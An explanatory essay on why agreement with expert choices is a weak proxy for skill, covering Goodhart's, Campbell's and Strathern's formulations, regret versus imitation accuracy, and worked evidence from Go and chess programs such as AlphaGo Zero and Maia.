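# When Matching Past Choices Stands In for Skill: Proxy Measures, Goodhart's Law and How to Validate a Better Measure

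## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the habit of scoring agreement

In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind compared two Go programs with the same neural network design. One had learned from records of human games, and the other only by playing against itself. The program trained on human games was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program beat it after less than a day of training (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

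Ranking the two programs by how often they agreed with experts would have put them in the wrong order. Ranking by agreement is still common in hiring, driving and games because agreement is easier to measure than skill.

The *target* is what the evaluator wants to know or improve, such as playing strength or job performance. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity the evaluator uses in its place. Agreement is one proxy, usually measured as *imitation accuracy*, the share of cases in which a system or person matches the *reference choices*. These are recorded past decisions, usually made by experts. In the Go comparison, they were moves from professional games, and a program matched when it gave the human's move the highest probability.

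*Skill* is the ability to bring about good results in a task, whether or not one makes the same choices as others did. A *realised outcome* is what happened after someone acted on a choice, such as a game won or a job done well. Many outcomes together are much better evidence of skill than a single outcome, which is poor evidence because weak players sometimes win and sound decisions sometimes turn out badly.

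The *Elo rating* is a standard measure of playing strength in games, calculated from wins and losses. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. The calculation does not include the moves a player chose, so a program can earn a high rating with moves that no expert would play.

The same terms apply outside games. Suppose a publishing house wants editors who can pick books that will sell. It gives each applicant a hundred manuscripts from its archive and counts how often the applicant's decision to accept or reject matches the house's original decision. The target is skill at picking books that will sell, the reference choices are the house's past decisions, and the proxy is the number of matches. The realised outcomes are sales, which the test does not use.

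### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which began as a half-joking remark about monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was estimating how much money people and firms in Britain held at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank cited this as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank credit, which had been in force almost continuously since 1939. If the relationship held, changing interest rates would be enough to keep money growth steady.

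A new regime without the controls began in 1971. Over the next two years, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, while the equation for M1 kept working.

Goodhart saw a pattern in other countries too. Central banks had tended to choose as their guide whichever measure of money had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and it was mostly the chosen measure whose relationship then broke down worst. This led Goodhart to write, in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The paper is now easiest to find as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's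 law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation".

The modesty is fair, because 1973 and 1974 brought an oil shock, a property boom and bust and a sharp rise in inflation, any of which could have upset the equations. Also, whoever picks the steadiest of several series on past data will tend to pick one that was steady partly by luck, and that series will look worse afterwards even if nobody uses it for control. Goodhart himself explains the British case largely by a change of rules. Once the controls had gone, banks bid for large deposits with higher interest rates, until some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. This is close to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that when the authorities change their policy, the people it affects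 change their behaviour. Goodhart considers his law somewhat wider, because the authorities also have a reason to announce success, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to do so.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea earlier. A version of Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, was presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two discoveries as independent, with Campbell's the first. Campbell argued that the more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He gave school tests as an example. Under normal teaching aimed at general competence, he thought, test scores may well be valuable indicators of what pupils have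 achieved. When scores become the goal of the teaching, they lose that value, and the teaching suffers as well.

Most people know neither sentence. The one they quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had stated it in much the same way a year before under Goodhart's name. One of Strathern's illustrations was the 2:1, the upper second-class degree: the more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. (The word "target" has a different sense in Strathern's sentence from the one defined above. There it means the number that people try to hit, which is the proxy. Here it means the thing behind the number.)

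These are three different claims. Goodhart claimed only that a correlation *tends* to collapse. Campbell's claim is a matter of degree, and he included a harm that the other two leave out, which is that an indicator can damage teaching even while it remains fairly informative about pupils. Strathern's version has neither qualification, which makes it memorable but, read literally, too strong. Chess players have chased rating points for decades, and ratings still predict who will win, presumably because the main way to raise an Elo rating is to win games, which is what the rating is supposed to reflect. How badly a measure suffers under pressure depends on what, besides the target, can raise it.

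### Two gaps between proxy and target

All three authors were thinking of measures that had once been useful, since a regularity has to exist before it can collapse. Yet people often cite Goodhart's law against measures that never tracked their target well, and this confuses two gaps between measure and target that have different causes.

The *initial gap* is the distance between proxy and target before anyone acts on the score. In the publishing house, the old editors may have followed fashion, or turned down long novels because paper was expensive. An applicant who is better than they were at judging what sells would then often disagree with them and score badly, even though nobody has cheated or even prepared for the test. The initial gap varies in size, and a measure with some gap may still be worth using. Campbell, in the same paper, praised psychologists for recognising degrees of validity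 "lying between total worthlessness and utter perfection".

The *induced gap* opens when someone uses the score to select, reward or train, and only this gap is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Suppose the old editors were excellent, and that among applicants who had never heard of the test, those who agreed with them most went on to pick the best sellers. Once applicants learn about the test, they study the house's back catalogue. Their agreement with the old editors rises, but they get no better at judging an unfamiliar manuscript.

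The Go result shows both problems. Agreement with professionals would have been an imperfect guide to strength in any case, because there are strong moves that professionals did not play. But one of the two programs had also been trained to predict human moves and the other had not, so ranking them by agreement partly reflected that difference in training.

An induced gap can appear even where the original measurement was honest and careful. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, show this with a small model. A statistician fits a prediction formula to clean past data and publishes it, as a lender might with a credit score. Later applicants know the formula, and each can alter the inputs at a cost. Take a single input with a positive weight β in the formula, and let shifting it by an amount *a* cost the applicant (*c*/2)*a*², where *c* sets how expensive manipulation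 is. The shift raises the score by β*a*, so the applicant's net gain is

β*a* − (*c*/2)*a*²,

which is largest at *a* = β/*c*. The score goes up by β × β/*c*, or β²/*c*, and the outcome that the score should predict does not move at all. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, every applicant shifts the input by half a unit and every score comes out one point too high. Doubling the weight would quadruple the error, so the inputs that the formula relies on most are also the ones that people have most reason to fake.

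In this version everyone inflates their score by the same amount, so the ranking of applicants doesn't change, and a statistician who knows the cost of manipulation can correct the scores by lowering the formula's constant term. Applicants still bear this cost for no gain, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. If the cost depends instead on the percentage by which someone changes an input, people with larger true values inflate by more, and the statistician has to reduce the formula's weights. Both corrections require knowing what manipulation costs, and few evaluators do. If costs differ between people, the ranking can also change.

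The distinction between the two gaps matters to an evaluator mainly because different checks find them. Comparing old scores with old results can expose an initial gap before anyone relies on the score. It cannot rule out an induced gap, however large the archive, because the archive predates the pressure. Manheim likewise separates the problem of specifying metrics closer to the true goal from the problems a metric causes once in use, and solving one does not solve the other.

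### Why evaluators score agreement anyway

Agreement is easier to measure than skill. The records often exist already, since Go servers store games, courts and hospitals keep files, and firms know whom they hired. A computer then only has to compare two lists and report a percentage. Measuring playing strength takes more work. To decide whether a new version of their self-taught network improved on the current best, Silver and colleagues had the two play 400 games and required the new version to win more than 55 per cent of them, so that it would not be promoted by luck alone.

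Scoring agreement also doesn't require anyone to carry out the choices being scored. A driving system can output the steering angle it would have chosen without controlling a car, and a medical program can recommend a treatment without a patient receiving it. The results also come sooner. The publishing house would wait two or three years for its new editors' sales figures, while the archive test takes an afternoon.

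A better reason for scoring agreement, which critics sometimes overlook, is that experts are usually experts because their choices work. Most of a beginner's departures from expert practice are mistakes, so more agreement probably means more skill. The inference weakens as the person or system being tested approaches the experts' level, and above that level a departure may be an improvement. Silver and colleagues make a similar point about training, that even reliable expert data may limit how well systems that learn to replicate it can perform. They add that such data is often expensive or unavailable, so the first attraction of scoring agreement, the ready-made archive, exists only in some fields.

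Accounting researchers use the word *surrogation* for when a measure replaces, in a manager's mind, the thing it was meant to measure. For example, a manager responsible for raising customer satisfaction starts to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Tying pay to the score makes this worse, but it can happen even without that incentive. An evaluator who reads "agrees with experts 60 per cent of the time" every week for a year may well start to read it as "60 per cent as good as an expert", which it does not mean.

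When imitation is the goal, agreement measures the target itself, or a large part of it. For example, a chess program built as a sparring partner for learners might be meant to play like a person with an Elo rating of 1500. It should make the moves such people make, including blunders, and a brilliant move that no 1500 player would find counts as a fault. But a program that always plays the most common move at that level will match more moves than one that varies its play as people do. It may also be stronger than the people it copies, because each of them blunders in different places and the most common move is often sound. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether imitation means matching single moves or playing whole games at a human level.

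An agreement score is evidence of skill, but its strength is unknown until the evaluator tests it, which is best done in order. The evaluator first states exactly what the score counts and what it ignores, then compares it with realised outcomes. This comparison is easiest in games. It is harder in driving, where each decision changes the next situation, in hiring, where outcomes exist only for the people hired, and in research, where results may take years. A score that passes can still fail in use, so the evaluator next tries to predict what selecting or training on it will reward. Writers on Goodhart's law distinguish at least four ways this can go wrong. The evaluator can then choose a measure and collect the data needed to make it a *validated proxy*, a measure shown to track the target over the intended range and for the intended use.

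## What an agreement score counts and what it leaves out

Suppose an evaluator has *N* recorded cases. In case *i* the reference choice is *r*ᵢ, and the system or person under test chooses *d*ᵢ. Imitation accuracy, the share of matches, is then

*A* = (1/*N*) × Σ match(*d*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ).

Here "match" is 1 when the two choices are the same and 0 when they differ, and Σ adds up these values over all cases. Researchers who build chess programs to imitate people call this score move-matching accuracy (for example, Dziwniel and Lu, 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*).

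*Regret* is how much expected result a choice loses compared with the best one available. To calculate it, the evaluator needs a value for each choice. Let *V*ᵢ(*c*) be the expected result of making choice *c* in case *i*, such as the chance of going on to win the game, and let *b*ᵢ be the best choice available. Average regret is

*R* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*V*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) − *V*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ)).

The formula for *A* does not include *V*, so *A* does not depend on how good a choice is. If one of the mistakes became ten times as bad, *R* would rise and *A* would stay the same. Replacing the expert's record with a beginner's would change *A* but not *R*, because the formula for *R* does not include *r*.

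Chess is convenient for estimating *V* because engines such as Stockfish judge positions far better than people do. Dziwniel and Lu measure how far a move falls below the engine's best one in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary written by language models, instead subtracts the win probability of the played move from that of the engine's best move, which is regret as defined here. It uses win probability because the same loss in centipawns can have very different consequences. Giving away a pawn may lose a level game, but a player who is a queen ahead will probably still win. Both methods rely on an engine's estimates, so the accuracy of a regret figure is limited by the accuracy of the engine.

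### A thousand positions

An invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. An expert has played a move in each of 1,000 positions. In 500 of them, the expert played the single best move. In 200, the expert played one of two equally good moves. In the other 300, the expert made an error.

A player who never makes errors, and who picks at random when two moves are equally good, faces the same positions. This player matches the expert in all 500 positions where the expert played the single best move, in about 100 of the 200 ties, and in none of the 300 positions where the expert made an error. The total is about 600 matches, so a player who made no errors scores about 60 per cent.

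An imitator trained on the expert's games matches 450 of the 500 single best moves and gets the other 50 wrong. In the ties, it plays the expert's move 150 times and the other good move 50 times, and neither counts as an error. It copies 150 of the expert's 300 errors. In the other 150 cases, it finds the best move 75 times and makes a different error 75 times. The imitator has 750 matches, or 75 per cent, and 50 + 150 + 75 = 275 errors.

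| | Flawless player | Imitator | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches where one move was best (500) | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Matches where two moves were equally good (200) | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Matches where the expert erred (300) | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Imitation accuracy | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Errors | 0 | 275 | 300 |

The scores rank the three players in the reverse of the correct order. The imitator's 50 extra matches in the ties cancel out the 50 best moves it missed, so its entire 15-point lead over the flawless player comes from copied errors.

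Real imitators do less well than this one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its program Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of human moves in online games, a record at the time. Ties between moves are also common in real games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used Stockfish to estimate the gap in win probability between the best and second-best move in each position. As the gap widened, all the programs they tested matched the human move more often. In many positions with only one good move, that move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

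A disagreement with a stronger player is an error only if the two moves differ in value. The blogger Gavin overlooked ties when interpreting the play of AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program of Silver and colleagues. The program disagreed with professionals on about half of their moves, and since it was far stronger than any human, Gavin concluded that even the best humans make suboptimal moves at least half the time. In the invented example, the expert disagrees with the flawless player 40 per cent of the time but errs only 30 per cent of the time.

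### The ceiling for a flawless player

The example follows a general rule. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the reference choice was right, meaning that it was a best choice, tied or not. Whenever a flawless player matches the reference, the choice they share is a best one, so the reference was right in that case. The matches therefore cannot outnumber the cases in which the reference was right:

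*A* ≤ *q* for any flawless player.

In the example, *q* is 70 per cent. The flawless player would score that high only if they happened to settle every tie as the expert did. Settling ties at random lowers the score to 60 per cent.

A score *A* above *q* therefore proves that at least *A* − *q* of the cases are copied errors. The imitator scored 75 per cent, so it must have copied at least 50 errors, and it actually copied 150. *TamilEOT* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a real test, in which programs listen to Tamil telephone speech and decide whether the speaker has finished. About 97.1 per cent of the test's labels were correct, so a program that scored much higher than that would have to be agreeing with some of the labellers' mistakes. The 97.1 per cent figure is a rough estimate based on 197 clips checked by one listener, who was wrong about three of them. The best program scored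 86.13 per cent, so this limit did not yet matter.

An agreement score guarantees only a minimum share of correct choices, which can be far below the actual share. If 75 per cent of choices match the reference and the reference is right in 70 per cent of cases, then at least 75 + 70 − 100 = 45 per cent of choices must both match the reference and be right. The imitator was actually right 72.5 per cent of the time.

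Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a stronger guarantee for tasks in which each case has one right answer. They add the assumption that, where the reference is wrong, the system under test chooses the right answer more often than it chooses any particular wrong one. Agreement with the reference is then never higher than the system's true accuracy. In cases the reference got right, agreeing with it is the same as being right. In the remaining cases, the system can agree only by repeating the reference's wrong answer, which by assumption it does less often than it chooses the right one.

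The imitator breaks this assumption. On the expert's 300 errors, it repeats the error 150 times and finds the best move only 75 times, so its agreement (75 per cent) is higher than its true accuracy (72.5 per cent). An evaluator cannot test the assumption from agreement scores alone, because the test requires knowing where the reference choices were wrong. The assumption is least safe for systems trained on the same experts who supply the reference choices, because these systems have had the best opportunity to learn those experts' errors.

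Mistakes in the reference do not always spoil a ranking, though. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the case in which people who sometimes err mark a model's answers as right or wrong, and it works for matches too. Let θ be the share of cases in which the system under test is right, *s* the chance of a match when it is right, and α the chance of a match when it is wrong. Then

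*A* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ).

With *s* = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time scores 86 per cent. Both scores are too low, but they are in the correct order. An evaluator who knows *s* and α can calculate the true accuracy from the agreement score *A* as θ = (*A* − α)/(*s* − α).

This requires *s* and α to be the same for every system being compared. In the 1,000 positions they differ widely. The flawless player matches the expert on 60 per cent of its good moves. The imitator matches on 83 per cent of its good moves (600 of 725) and 55 per cent of its bad ones (150 of 275). For the perfect copy both figures are 100 per cent, so the divisor *s* − α is zero and the score contains no information about skill.

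### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors is better than counting matches, but it still treats all errors as equal. Suppose each of the imitator's 275 errors lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points, or 0.02 of a win. The imitator then loses 5.5 wins in total. Another player makes only 100 errors in the same positions but loses 0.10 of a win on each, or 10 wins in total. The player with fewer errors has the higher regret. The two would have equal regret if each of the 100 errors lost 0.055 of a win.

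The imitator can make fewer errors than the expert and still be the worse player. If every error loses 0.02 wins, the expert's 300 errors lose 6 wins and the imitator's 275 lose 5.5. But an expert's errors may be fairly mild, because players who often make terrible ones do not become experts, and nothing similar limits how bad the imitator's new errors can be. If its 150 copied errors lose 0.02 wins each and its 125 new ones lose 0.04 each, the imitator loses 3 + 5 = 8 wins, 2 more than the expert.

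*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a more drastic case, in which a program learns to drive along the edge of a cliff by imitating an expert, and every disagreement with the expert counts as equally bad. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A program trained only to agree might therefore learn to drive off the cliff at once.

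Their remedy is to train on costs. The program performs the task up to a random moment, tries an action, and hands control to the expert. The training data include the total cost from that point to the end, so an action gets a very high cost if even the expert can't avoid the cliff after it. The program learns to choose low-cost actions, whether or not the expert would have chosen them.

This exposes an ambiguity in *V*, because the expected result of a choice depends on who makes the later decisions. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. If the expert can handle the narrow road and the program cannot, results measured with the expert driving will favour the narrow road, and the program will eventually fall off. An evaluator who calculates regret should therefore state who is assumed to make the later decisions. Small driving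 errors can also compound, since each one may lead to a situation the expert never faced.

### Averaging

An imitator can be better than the people it imitates. Suppose five players each choose between the same two moves, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three players are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, the chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and the chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵ = 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so an imitator that always picks the majority's move is right about 68 per cent of the time.

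A program trained on many people's games and set to play the most likely move does something similar, which *Transcendence* (2024) describes as a majority vote among the experts in the training data. Chess experiments have produced programs that play better than the people whose games they learned from. The vote helps only if the players are usually right and make different mistakes. If each of the five were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 32 per cent of the time, and if all five made the same mistakes, voting would change nothing.

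The improvement barely raises the agreement score. Suppose a sixth player, also right 60 per cent of the time and independent of the others, supplies the reference choices. Another player of the same standard matches the sixth when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases. The majority of five matches in 54 per cent of cases and a flawless player in 60 per cent. Because the errors are independent and there are no ties, agreement ranks the players correctly, but scores range only from 52 to 60 per cent while skill ranges from 60 to 100 per cent.

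The vote also removes many blunders. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports that the Otter program, trained to predict human chess moves, systematically predicts fewer blunders than people make.

Something similar happens with a single judge. Psychologists fit a simple equation to a judge's own past judgements, for example a weighted sum of the symptoms in a patient's file, and then use the equation in place of the judge. They call this *bootstrapping*. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analyse it with a standard formula for how well judgements correlate with the truth. Leaving out a term for whatever the equation fails to capture, the formula is

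*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ,

where *r*ₐ is the correlation between the judgements and the truth, *R*ₑ is how well the available cues can predict the truth, *G* is how closely the judge's way of weighing them resembles the best way, and *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency. A person who gives the same file a different rating on a bad day has an *R*ₛ below 1. An equation is perfectly consistent. With *G* = 0.8, *R*ₑ = 0.7 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, the judge's correlation with the truth is about 0.45 and the equation's is 0.56, although the equation knows nothing that it did not get from the judge.

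Across 35 studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann found that the equations were generally more accurate than the judges, and they found no clear evidence that this depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. For nine nuclear medicine physicians who estimated the probability of heart disease from patient profiles, the equation's correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the physicians' own. But for ten clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, the equations' correlation was 0.14 to 0.17 lower than the clinicians'. Presumably those clinicians used the material in some way that a weighted sum does not capture.

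An equation of this kind disagrees with its judge mostly where the judge was inconsistent. The equation usually does better than the judge because it is consistent, so counting those disagreements as failures would penalise it for that consistency.

### Cues that predict people

Imitation accuracy can also rise because a system has information that helps it predict what people will do but doesn't help it decide what they should do. In chess, the best move depends on the current position and a few facts such as which castling rights remain. The moves that led to the position don't affect which move is best, except that a player might use them to guess an opponent's weaknesses.

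Previous moves help to predict what people will play, since people form plans and stick to them. Kumar S trained one version of Otter on the position and the players' ratings alone, and it matched 47.6 per cent of human moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 per cent, and also adding the time control and remaining clock time raised it to 55.2 per cent. Monroe and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, when they gave one of their smaller programs the seven previous positions as well as the current one.

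A program can match more human moves while playing worse, and the most direct evidence comes from games played against the clock. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical programs on online games, but only one could see how much time the players had left. When players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, the program that could see the clock matched 59.05 per cent of human moves and the other matched 56.61 per cent. The program that could see the clock also blundered in 11.4 per cent of these positions, compared with 9.5 per cent for the other program and 11.6 per cent for the human players. When the researchers gave it false inputs showing plenty of time on the same boards, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

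The researchers measured matching using each program's most likely move, and blunders using moves drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities. But the false-clock test keeps the board fixed, so the extra blunders must come from the information about time. Dziwniel and Lu wanted a program that plays like a person, and by that standard it improved. An evaluator using agreement to measure playing strength would have wrongly concluded that the program had become a stronger player.

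A change that improves play can also lower agreement. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let their human-imitating program search ahead before choosing a move, as the strongest engines do, its matching accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Outside games, one such cue is the outcome of the previous case. Manasvini Singh, a health economist at UMass Amherst, analysed the records of 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals. After complications in a vaginal delivery, a physician was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient. After complications in a caesarean, the physician was 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery. Singh sees no clinical reason why one patient's complications should affect the decision for the next. A program given the previous patient's outcome would predict these physicians' choices slightly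 better, and by following its predictions it would repeat their mistake. The effect is small, so it would add little to an agreement score, but a record of past decisions may contain many such habits.

### Sorting the disagreements

An evaluator who has the choices and estimates of their value can learn more by separating agreements from disagreements than by calculating the percentage of agreement. When the system and the expert make the same choice, they have the same regret. The difference in their total regret therefore comes entirely from the disagreements, which are the cases to examine first.

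The evaluator also has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess, uses cut-offs from the chess site Lichess: a loss of 10 percentage points of win probability is an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder. *Hallucinations on the Board* left out the 60 of its 325 positions in which the played move lost between 10 and 20 points, because human annotators often disagree with the engine there, sometimes for good practical reasons. Excluding borderline cases is sensible when sorting moves into good and bad, but an evaluator measuring total regret should keep them, since many small losses can add up to a large one.

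The list below uses the imitator's 250 disagreements with the expert as an example, with every error costing 0.02 of a win.

- Worse: the share of disagreements in which the judged choice had the lower value, and the total loss. The imitator has 50 of these, or 20 per cent, which cost it 1 win.
- Equal: the share in which the two choices were worth the same. There are 125, or 50 per cent, made up of 50 harmless ties and 75 cases in which the imitator and the expert made different errors of the same size.
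- Better: the share in which the judged choice had the higher value, and the total gain. There are 75, or 30 per cent, which gain 1.5 wins, so the imitator finishes half a win ahead of the expert.
- Wrong together: the number of matches in which both choices were errors, and their total cost. The imitator has 150 of these, costing 3 wins. They do not affect the comparison with the expert, but they make up more than half of the imitator's own regret of 5.5 wins.

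## Checking agreement against results in Go and chess

Board games are especially good for checking an agreement score because researchers can measure both agreement and results for the same program. They can compare its moves with millions of human moves stored on game servers, then have it play games in which the rules determine the winner. They can also repeat games easily, so luck rarely obscures a large difference in strength.

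### Go networks against GnuGo

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained neural networks of five sizes to predict human moves in games from the KGS Go server. They measured agreement on 2 million positions from games the networks had not seen. Then each network played GnuGo, a traditional search program. The networks played whichever move they rated most likely, without looking ahead.

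For comparison, the researchers listed two other players. One was an 8-layer network from Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), a separate project that appeared at the same time. The other was a member of their own team, a strong amateur with the rank of 6 dan. (A layer is one stage of a network's calculation, and more or wider layers make a larger network.)

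| Player | Agreement with human moves | Games won against GnuGo | Elo lead over GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3.4% | −580 |
| 3 layers, wide | 48.0% | 61.8% | +80 |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% | +290 |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 94.7% | +500 |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% | +620 |
| Separate 8-layer network | 44.4% | 86% | +320 |
| 6-dan human | about 52% | 100% | – |

The last column converts the win rate *w* into an Elo lead with the standard formula, 400 × log₁₀(*w*/(1 − *w*)). Elo leads are easier to compare than win rates, which can barely rise once a player wins nearly every game.

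Across the first five rows, from the narrow 3-layer network to the 10-layer one, the relationship between agreement and Elo is almost a straight line. Each extra percentage point of agreement came with about 64 Elo points. The last step, to 12 layers, looks steeper, but both of the largest networks beat GnuGo so often that a few games either way would change the estimate a lot.

The 8-layer network does not fit the same line. It matched 44.4 per cent of moves, so the line predicts that it would win about 30 per cent of its games against GnuGo, but it won 86 per cent. That is about the win rate the line predicts for a network with 51 or 52 per cent agreement.

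A single input may explain much of this. The networks of Maddison and colleagues received the number of turns since someone had played at each point on the board. Go players often answer close to the last move, so this input helps a great deal in predicting their moves. Clark and Storkey left it out because they worried that a network would learn to play near the last stone instead of judging the position. They also noted that the earlier moves come from experts in the training data but from a weaker opponent or the network itself in real games, so a network that relied on them could play badly.

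Maddison and colleagues cite an earlier network whose agreement fell from 34.6 to 21.8 per cent when the previous moves were removed from its input. Leaving out previous moves would lower a network's agreement much more than its strength, even if including them does no harm in play. Maddison and colleagues found the idea that including them does harm interesting, but they did not test it.

The accuracies may not be strictly comparable, because they come from different tests. Both teams used KGS games, but Clark and Storkey used only games by high-ranked players. The other team's games covered a range of ranks, and its full networks also received the rank of the player whose move they were predicting. The choice of games can shift a score by several points. Silver and colleagues' human-trained network matched 60.4 per cent of moves in amateur games from KGS and 54.3 per cent in professional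 games.

Two networks can match human moves about equally often and still differ greatly in playing strength. A smaller network by Clark and Storkey matched 36.8 per cent of moves in professional games and won 71 per cent of its games against GnuGo. The narrow 3-layer network matched slightly more moves, 37.5 per cent on KGS games, but won only 3.4 per cent of its games against GnuGo.

The 6-dan player matched fewer moves than the two largest networks but beat GnuGo every time, while the networks still lost some games to it. The player's match rate of 52 per cent is rough, with a stated margin of 5.8 points either way. If that margin is a standard error, the player judged only about 75 positions, and the true rate could be from about 40 to 64 per cent. The player's true rate may therefore be no lower than the networks', but the result does show that "human-level accuracy" is weak evidence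 of playing at a human level.

### A self-taught player that matched fewer moves

In 2017, Silver and colleagues tested three Go networks on the same professional games. One was trained on human games, and the other two were self-taught. The human-trained network and the smaller self-taught one shared a design with 20 blocks of layers. The larger self-taught network had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days, compared with three days for the smaller one.

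| Network | Agreement with professional moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched human players' moves more often than the smaller self-taught program, by three to five percentage points, but the self-taught program was playing better within a day of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

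The last column measures how well each network predicts the winner rather than the next move. In each position, the network estimates the chance that the player to move will win, and the error is the average squared difference between this estimate and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Always answering 50 per cent would give an error of 0.25. The human-trained network has the largest error, so accuracy at predicting results ranks the two methods correctly, while accuracy at predicting moves does not.

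This is weaker support for outcome prediction than it first appears. When training the human-trained network, the researchers gave predicting results only a hundredth of the normal weight because such networks tend to memorise results, which may partly explain its larger error. The measure also puts the 20-block self-taught network slightly ahead of the 40-block one, which was presumably stronger. The paper's main text describes the human-trained network as better at predicting who won professional games, which contradicts the figures in the table.

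The human-trained network was probably held back because its training stopped at imitation. Human data was not in itself the handicap, since AlphaGo Master, a related program, also began with human games. It then improved by playing against itself and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games.

The self-taught program's openings suggest where some of its disagreements with professionals came from. During training it rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it later preferred new variations that nobody had known. After that, its choice was scored as a disagreement whenever a professional game followed the old sequence.

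Silver and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the design of the network. They trained four networks on the same 2 million games of self-play, then measured agreement with professionals and playing strength. Switching to a newer type of layer raised agreement and added more than 600 Elo points. AlphaGo had used separate networks to choose moves and to estimate who is winning. Merging them into one network added about another 600 points but slightly lowered agreement. Both changes reduced the error in predicting the winner.

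An evaluator who accepted only changes that raised agreement would have rejected an improvement of 600 points. Such programs search ahead before they move, and the search uses both the suggested moves and the estimate of who is winning, but agreement tests only the suggested moves. Agreement also doesn't measure how much the search itself helps. The 40-block network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched, but its agreement score is the same in both cases because the researchers calculated it from the network alone.

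### Chess programs that imitate people

Most people who build programs to predict human chess moves want agreement with human players for its own sake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's Maia is a family of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between Lichess players in a single 100-point rating band. The bands run from 1100 up to 1900. Each network takes the current position and the last 12 moves, six by each player, as input and selects a move without searching. The tests excluded opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

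Each network best predicted players close to its own band, usually one band higher. Peak accuracy was 50.8 per cent for Maia 1100 and 52.9 per cent for Maia 1900. Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the players' moves, depending on how far ahead it could look. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess from self-play, matched at most 46 per cent.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. They trained it on 169 million games and compared it with the older programs on three groups of players.

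| Program | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |

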